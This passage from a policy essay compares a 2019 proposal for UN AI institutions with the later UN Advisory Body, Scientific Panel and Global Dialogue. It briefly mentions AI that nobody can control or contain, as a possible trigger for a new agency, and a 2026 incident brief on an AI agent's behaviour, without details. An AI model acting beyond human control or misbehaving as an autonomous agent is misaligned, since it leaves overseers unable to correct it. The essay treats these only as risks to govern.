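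The submission's first objective was policy coordination, but the 2020 paper found that this does not always need a central body. Secretariats talk to each other, and organisations have cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention. Separate bodies can also try different policies and learn from the results. Sometimes they eventually merge, as many trade agreements did into the WTO, but that took decades, and there may not be as much time with AI. The paper also pointed out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so separate bodies would soon interfere with each other's work.

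Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be useful, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also doubted whether institutional structure was the real problem. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful, but they had US support and may simply have institutionalised American power. States with a technological lead have mostly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and a new institution would not change their interests.

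They advised monitoring the existing patchwork of bodies first. Researchers should measure whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without prompting. Researchers could use expert surveys, network analysis and automated comparison of documents. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN Chief Executives Board could then review the results regularly. This advice is sensible but has a weakness, which they partly acknowledged. They expected early decisions to constrain later ones, so by the time monitoring showed that fragmentation had failed, the existing bodies might be hard to replace. They also set no threshold for deciding that it had failed.

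### What became of the Canadian–French panel

The Cambridge and Oxford researchers had hoped that the Canadian–French panel would grow into a truly intergovernmental body. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations over a replacement moved to the OECD. Cihon and colleagues found that these were still under way in early 2020. The OECD has far more members than the G7, but most are rich countries and China is not a member.

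Fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched the replacement in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD. Its expert working groups published reports on subjects such as responsible AI. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work under the same name, with 44 member countries. It survived by staying a partnership of willing governments, which suggests that the 2020 paper was right about breadth and depth, but it never became the universal scientific body that Kemp and colleagues wanted.

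### Later scholarship

The 2020 paper and the review of proposed AI institutions by Maas and Villalobos both discuss the submission and share authors with it. The review classified the submission's components. Among political scientists elsewhere, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) cited the 2020 paper in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* when they described the field as strongly decentralised, with no core regulatory body at the global level. They also reported a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. The number of initiatives was clearly growing, but these counts do not show whether the initiatives worked together.

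By 2023 some researchers at AI companies were also proposing international institutions. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists eight functions the world might need and assigns them to four possible institutions. The last column of the table adds the closest match in the 2019 submission.

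| Function | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Closest match in the submission |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | AI Safety Project | UNAIRO, as a secondary goal |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | UNAIRO, in part |
| Distribute AI and enable access | Frontier AI Collaborative | UNAIRO, in part |
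| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordinator, by helping states negotiate |
| Help countries apply the standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Control inputs such as chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |

The proposals differ most in the last three rows. Ho and colleagues thought that states might eventually need to check on each other and restrict dangerous inputs, and the submission had no body for either task. They also split UNAIRO's work between two institutions and saw problems with both. The Collaborative would struggle to spread a dual-use technology widely without also helping people who would misuse it. The Safety Project might not get access to the companies' best models, and moving safety researchers out of the leading laboratories might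 not be worthwhile. Kemp and colleagues had hoped that UNAIRO would draw talent away from competition, but researchers who leave a leading laboratory also move away from the systems that most need study.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and describes the present decentralised work as beneficial. It was responding to calls from people such as Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

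Maas has moved somewhat in the same direction. His book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) grew out of a doctoral thesis he completed in Copenhagen in 2021. Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that Maas resists the search for a single institutional blueprint and sees possibilities in a fragmented, changing system. Maas offers tools for judging whether any regime is effective, resilient and coherent, rather than recommending one. He still sees a role for new institutions, and the summary in the Institute for Law & AI's *OUP Book* describes the work as scaffolding for them.

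Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's later advisory body on AI, thinks Maas pays too little attention to power. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, but a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. Governments can still control chips and markets, but they may not want to use that power for a common purpose. The same criticism applies to the 2019 submission, in which Kemp and colleagues suggested giving non-state groups votes and making those who cause harm pay for it. None of the three bodies they proposed could have ordered a company to delay a release.

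## The UN advisory body on AI and the institutions that followed, 2020 to 2026

The UN's follow-up to the High-level Panel's June 2019 report eventually produced two new institutions for AI, although the Panel had not asked for any in the report. More than 100 organisations sent comments on the report, and round tables of experts discussed its recommendations. António Guterres then set out his own plans in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), a report to the General Assembly (A/74/821).

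The Roadmap found three problems in international work on AI: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. Guterres said he would set up an advisory body of states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would guide him and let its members compare good practice.

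The advisory body described in the Roadmap took more than three years to appear. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, governments began to issue declarations on AI much faster, and in October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. All served in a personal capacity, although the Roadmap had listed governments and UN entities as members. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and co-chair Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister of state for AI.

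The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, days before the Summit of the Future in New York. On 22 September, world leaders at the summit adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that provided for a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 with resolution A/RES/79/325. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces the two bodies back through the Compact and the Advisory Body to the Roadmap. They therefore grew out of the process that the submission addressed, but this does not show that the submission influenced them.

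### What the Advisory Body recommended

The Advisory Body's main complaint was that many countries had been left out of AI governance. It looked at seven prominent AI agreements and declarations made outside the UN and found that the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

It also found disorder within the UN. The full UN report lists 27 existing UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, such as human rights treaties and trade agreements, and 23 of them are binding. Another 29 documents deal with AI specifically, but none of those is binding. The binding law was therefore written without AI in mind, and someone has to work out how it applies to AI.

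The final report made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged
- a policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders, twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies could compare definitions and find gaps
- a network of training and research centres to help countries build up skills
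- a global fund for computing power, data and models in countries without them
- a framework for the data that developers use to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six

States took up only some of these proposals. Just before the summit, the draft Compact included the panel, the dialogue and the fund but did not explicitly include the other four, Ermert reported in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*. She suspected that an office reporting directly to the Secretary-General went too far for some governments.

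### The agency it decided against

Guterres had invited the Advisory Body to go further. Its terms of reference allowed it to make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI, and some of the groups it consulted wanted a body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body declined to recommend such an agency for the time being, for three reasons: nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce; states would first have to accept treaty obligations for it to enforce; and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

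The final report nonetheless described what such an agency might do. It could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and check whether states keep their obligations. The Advisory Body also suggested what might justify creating one:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI that nobody can control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
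- signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024

The report gave no test for any of these thresholds, and it left the decision to start negotiations with member states, who would be free to ignore a threshold once AI had crossed it. The Advisory Body did warn that AI is so fast and opaque that a response may come too late if states wait for a threat to emerge. It hoped that regular scientific assessments and dialogue would prevent surprises, but UNEP needed ten years to get from a scientific warning to a treaty on the ozone layer, and that treaty did not limit any chemicals.

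The 2019 submission proposed a regime much weaker than the agency the Advisory Body described as a possibility, but stronger than the measures the Body recommended. Kemp and colleagues did not propose inspectors or any means of enforcement. They did want a body that would help states write new treaties, and the WTO was one of their models. The Advisory Body instead proposed an office that would act as "glue".

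### The submission's influence

The Roadmap's passages on AI show no sign of the submission, and the Advisory Body does not cite it when arguing for a scientific panel, an AI office and a possible future agency. This is weak evidence by itself that the submission had no influence, because UN reports often use ideas without citing a source, and the Advisory Body received more than 250 written contributions of its own.

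People who worked with both the High-level Panel and the Advisory Body could also have passed on the submission's ideas. Amandeep Singh Gill had jointly headed the High-level Panel's secretariat, and by the time of the Advisory Body he was the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. His office housed the Advisory Body's secretariat, and the final report lists him among the 39 members. If the submission reached the High-level Panel in 2019, it would have gone to Gill's staff. However, the Panel did not adopt the submission's ideas, and there is no record that Gill returned to them later.

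The Advisory Body's terms of reference repeat, in very similar words, the High-level Panel's duties to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect UN structures. Officials evidently reused their own earlier document. There is no comparable overlap in wording between the submission and the Advisory Body's report.

Jaan Tallinn is the other possible link. He co-founded CSER, where four of the seven authors worked, and sat on the Advisory Body. He may well have known about the submission, but he was not one of its authors, and he was only one of the Advisory Body's 39 members. The final report describes itself as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full. The concern about uncontrollable AI fits his interests, but other people involved shared it. For example, Chesterman, the Advisory Body's principal researcher, has since written that global AI governance mainly lacks red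 lines, especially for AI that nobody can control or contain.

The Advisory Body also drew on many other sources. For the scientific panel, it named the IPCC, the UN committee on atomic radiation and the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity. It also wanted the panel to build on a scientific report on advanced AI commissioned by the British government. For shared research, it looked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. For the fund, it looked to Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The submission mentioned none of these. Anyone who asks how the UN handles a difficult scientific subject will soon come across the IPCC, so two groups could easily propose similar panels independently.

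The most likely explanation is that the submission anticipated ideas that others reached later. It may have had some influence through unrecorded conversations, but the documents contain no evidence of this.

### The Scientific Panel and the proposed Intergovernmental Panel on AI

The Scientific Panel is the closest match to the 2019 proposal. Kemp and colleagues wanted an assessment every three years and quicker reports on urgent issues. The panel the General Assembly created has 40 experts and reports every year. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than a year after the resolution. In September it issued the kind of quick assessment the proposal had asked for, a brief on an incident involving an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

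The brief also shows why quick assessments are useful. In May 2024 the UN surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for the Advisory Body about how much they worried about 14 kinds of harm over the next 18 months. Disinformation and the use of AI in war ranked near the top. The experts worried least about unintended actions by autonomous systems other than weapons and unintended interactions between systems. A little over two years later, an agent's behaviour had become urgent enough for a special brief. A panel that reported only every three years, with an agenda based on the 2024 survey, could easily have missed it.

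The submission proposed an intergovernmental panel, whereas the Scientific Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. Guterres chose 40 names and submitted them to the General Assembly for appointment to three-year terms, so governments have a say over who sits on the panel.

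Neither design solves the problem of access to information. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to reduce the knowledge gap between AI companies and everyone else. It hoped companies would share what they knew, but did not propose giving the panel a right to demand data. It also said the panel would not necessarily do its own research, which leaves the panel dependent on what others publish.

### The Global Dialogue, the AI office and the proposed coordinator

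The submission proposed a coordinator to align existing rules and help states start new treaties. The UN has divided this role and dropped much of it.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in July 2026 and is due to meet once a year, half as often as the Advisory Body recommended. The Advisory Body expected governments to use the meetings to compare their approaches, hear from companies and civil society, discuss the scientists' findings and voluntarily report serious incidents. It thought this could lead to new norms and agreements over time. But a yearly meeting cannot keep officials and scientists working on one problem between sessions, the way UNEP did with the ozone layer.

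The proposed AI office would have been better suited to that work because it would have had permanent staff. But the Advisory Body limited the office's role to supporting the other new bodies, keeping the UN system informed and advising the Secretary-General, with a focus on civilian uses of AI. That focus would have left out several of the submission's main concerns, including human control over weapons, cyberwarfare and the military balance. The office would also have had no mandate to propose treaties.

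### The fund, the network and UNAIRO

UNAIRO has no real successor. Kemp and colleagues wanted one UN organisation to build AI itself, but the Advisory Body proposed spreading resources across national and regional centres. It described the network as a way to strengthen these centres, "not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data", and spoke of a "distributed-CERN" whose centres would share computing power. The fund would help the centres train small and medium-sized models, for example to advise farmers in their own language.

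This plan is probably more useful to poor countries than UNAIRO would have been, and it better supports the submission's aim of sharing the benefits of AI. According to the final report, none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters suitable for training large models was in a developing country. But the Advisory Body acknowledged that it could not promise computing power that even the richest companies struggled to get. The plan also does little for safety research on advanced systems, which UNAIRO might have done as a secondary task.

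The submission did not estimate the cost of UNAIRO. The Advisory Body estimated that its fund would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, but a lot by UN standards. The UN's joint fund for the Sustainable Development Goals received $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lower figure. Companies had given that fund only $83,155 in total since 2017. AI companies might give more to a fund for AI, but this record gives little reason to expect it.

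### Who decides, who pays and what binds

| 2019 component | Closest later body | Who decides | Who pays | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on AI | Scientific Panel | General Assembly appoints the experts, who write the reports | UN member states; experts work unpaid | No |
| Coordinator | Global Dialogue | Governments and other stakeholders discuss | UN member states | No |
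| Coordinator | AI office, as proposed | Secretary-General | UN Secretariat, with staff on loan from UN agencies | No |
| UNAIRO | Fund and capacity network, as proposed | For the fund, a mixed board including companies and civil society | Voluntary public and private contributions | No |

The UN did not adopt the submission's most unusual idea, which was to give non-state groups votes, as the International Labour Organization does. Companies and civil society can speak at the Global Dialogue, but only states vote in the General Assembly, which appoints the Scientific Panel. The proposed fund came closest to the idea, since its board would have included companies, philanthropists and civil society alongside governments. However, the board would have had power only over spending, not over rules.

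### Objections to the UN's role

Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote in 2024 for the Center for European Policy Analysis that the UN's AI plans looked like a "backroom UN power grab". She feared that a larger role for UN headquarters would help China and other authoritarian states, which had long wanted the UN to control the internet. She also objected to the procedure. The Advisory Body's main proposals appeared in drafts of the Global Digital Compact while its members were still debating them. UN officials then put the draft Compact through a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and European countries objected, partly because of the AI proposals.

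Her complaint about procedure is the stronger one. If the recommendations were in the draft Compact before the experts had finished, it is fair to ask how much influence the experts had. She also found it suspicious that the Advisory Body published its interim report after two months, but its terms of reference had set that deadline.

The charge of a power grab is harder to support. Artigas told reporters that the aim was to align the work of existing institutions and national regulators, and that the new bodies would not replace them. The bodies that states created can write reports and hold meetings. Alexander would probably answer that UN bodies tend to grow, and the Advisory Body said that its scientific panel could evolve and that states might later want an agency. But the General Assembly would have to approve any larger mandate, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

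AEI raised nearly the opposite objection, that the new bodies are too weak to matter. It argued that institutions that depend on consensus move slowly, that the UN cannot enforce what they agree on, and that the effort would mean little if the United States or China withdrew. These criticisms are all true of the current bodies, and most would also have applied to the regime proposed in 2019.

The Advisory Body's supporters can reply that a stronger design was not feasible. Chesterman writes that when states discussed the matter in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He worked on the final report, which made the same point, so the two should not count as independent evidence. But the governments that broke the silence procedure objected to a far more modest plan than an agency, which supports his account. He argues that it usually takes a crisis to create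 major international institutions. The League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol is his main example of states acting quickly without a comparable shock.

### Keeping the scientists independent

The Scientific Panel has to be independent of the governments that appoint it, the UN that supports it and the companies that hold most of the evidence.

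The rules partly protect the experts from government influence. Under the draft Compact of September 2024, member states would have nominated the experts. The later open call let people apply for themselves, which makes it harder for a government to fill a seat with a loyal official. No more than two candidates may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. But members serve terms of only three years, and any who want to stay on may prefer not to offend a powerful state.

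Money is also a weakness. AEI pointed out that the UN depends on funding from its members, above all the United States, which was reviewing its membership of all international organisations in 2025. AEI also doubted that scientists in poorer countries could afford to do much unpaid work. If they cannot, the panel will depend more on members with wealthy employers, and many of the wealthiest employers in AI are the companies the panel is assessing.

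### Positions in late 2026

The major powers were further apart at the end of 2026 than the consensus on the Compact had suggested. The United States opposed global governance of AI, while China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A Chinese-led organisation would give governments another forum, besides the UN, the OECD and the G7, in which to seek rules that suited them.

Chesterman noted that in mid-2026 governments seemed to be growing more willing to consider limits on uncontrollable AI because of worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview.

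On 23 November Guterres called for a multilateral framework for AI with independent oversight within a year. His proposal goes beyond his Advisory Body's 2024 recommendations and comes close to the agency that the Advisory Body had put off. It also goes beyond the 2019 submission, which had no body to check on states or companies. A year is very short for a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, took more than seven years to enter into force after states adopted it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework.
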